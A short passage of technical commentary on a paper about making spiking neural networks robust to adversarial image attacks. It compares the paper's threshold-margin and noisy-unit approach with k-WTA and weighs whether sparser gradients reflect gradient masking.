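*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has a more promising mechanism. It trains the network to keep potentials away from the threshold, and reports 40% fewer units close to it. A small change to the image should then flip fewer units, whereas k-WTA was designed to make small changes flip units as often as possible. The paper also makes the units noisy, and cites a smoother loss surface and sparser gradients as evidence that the method works. The smoother surface is encouraging, but the sparser gradients are ambiguous because masking can produce them too. If the noise stays on when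 the network classifies images, an attack also has to average over it.
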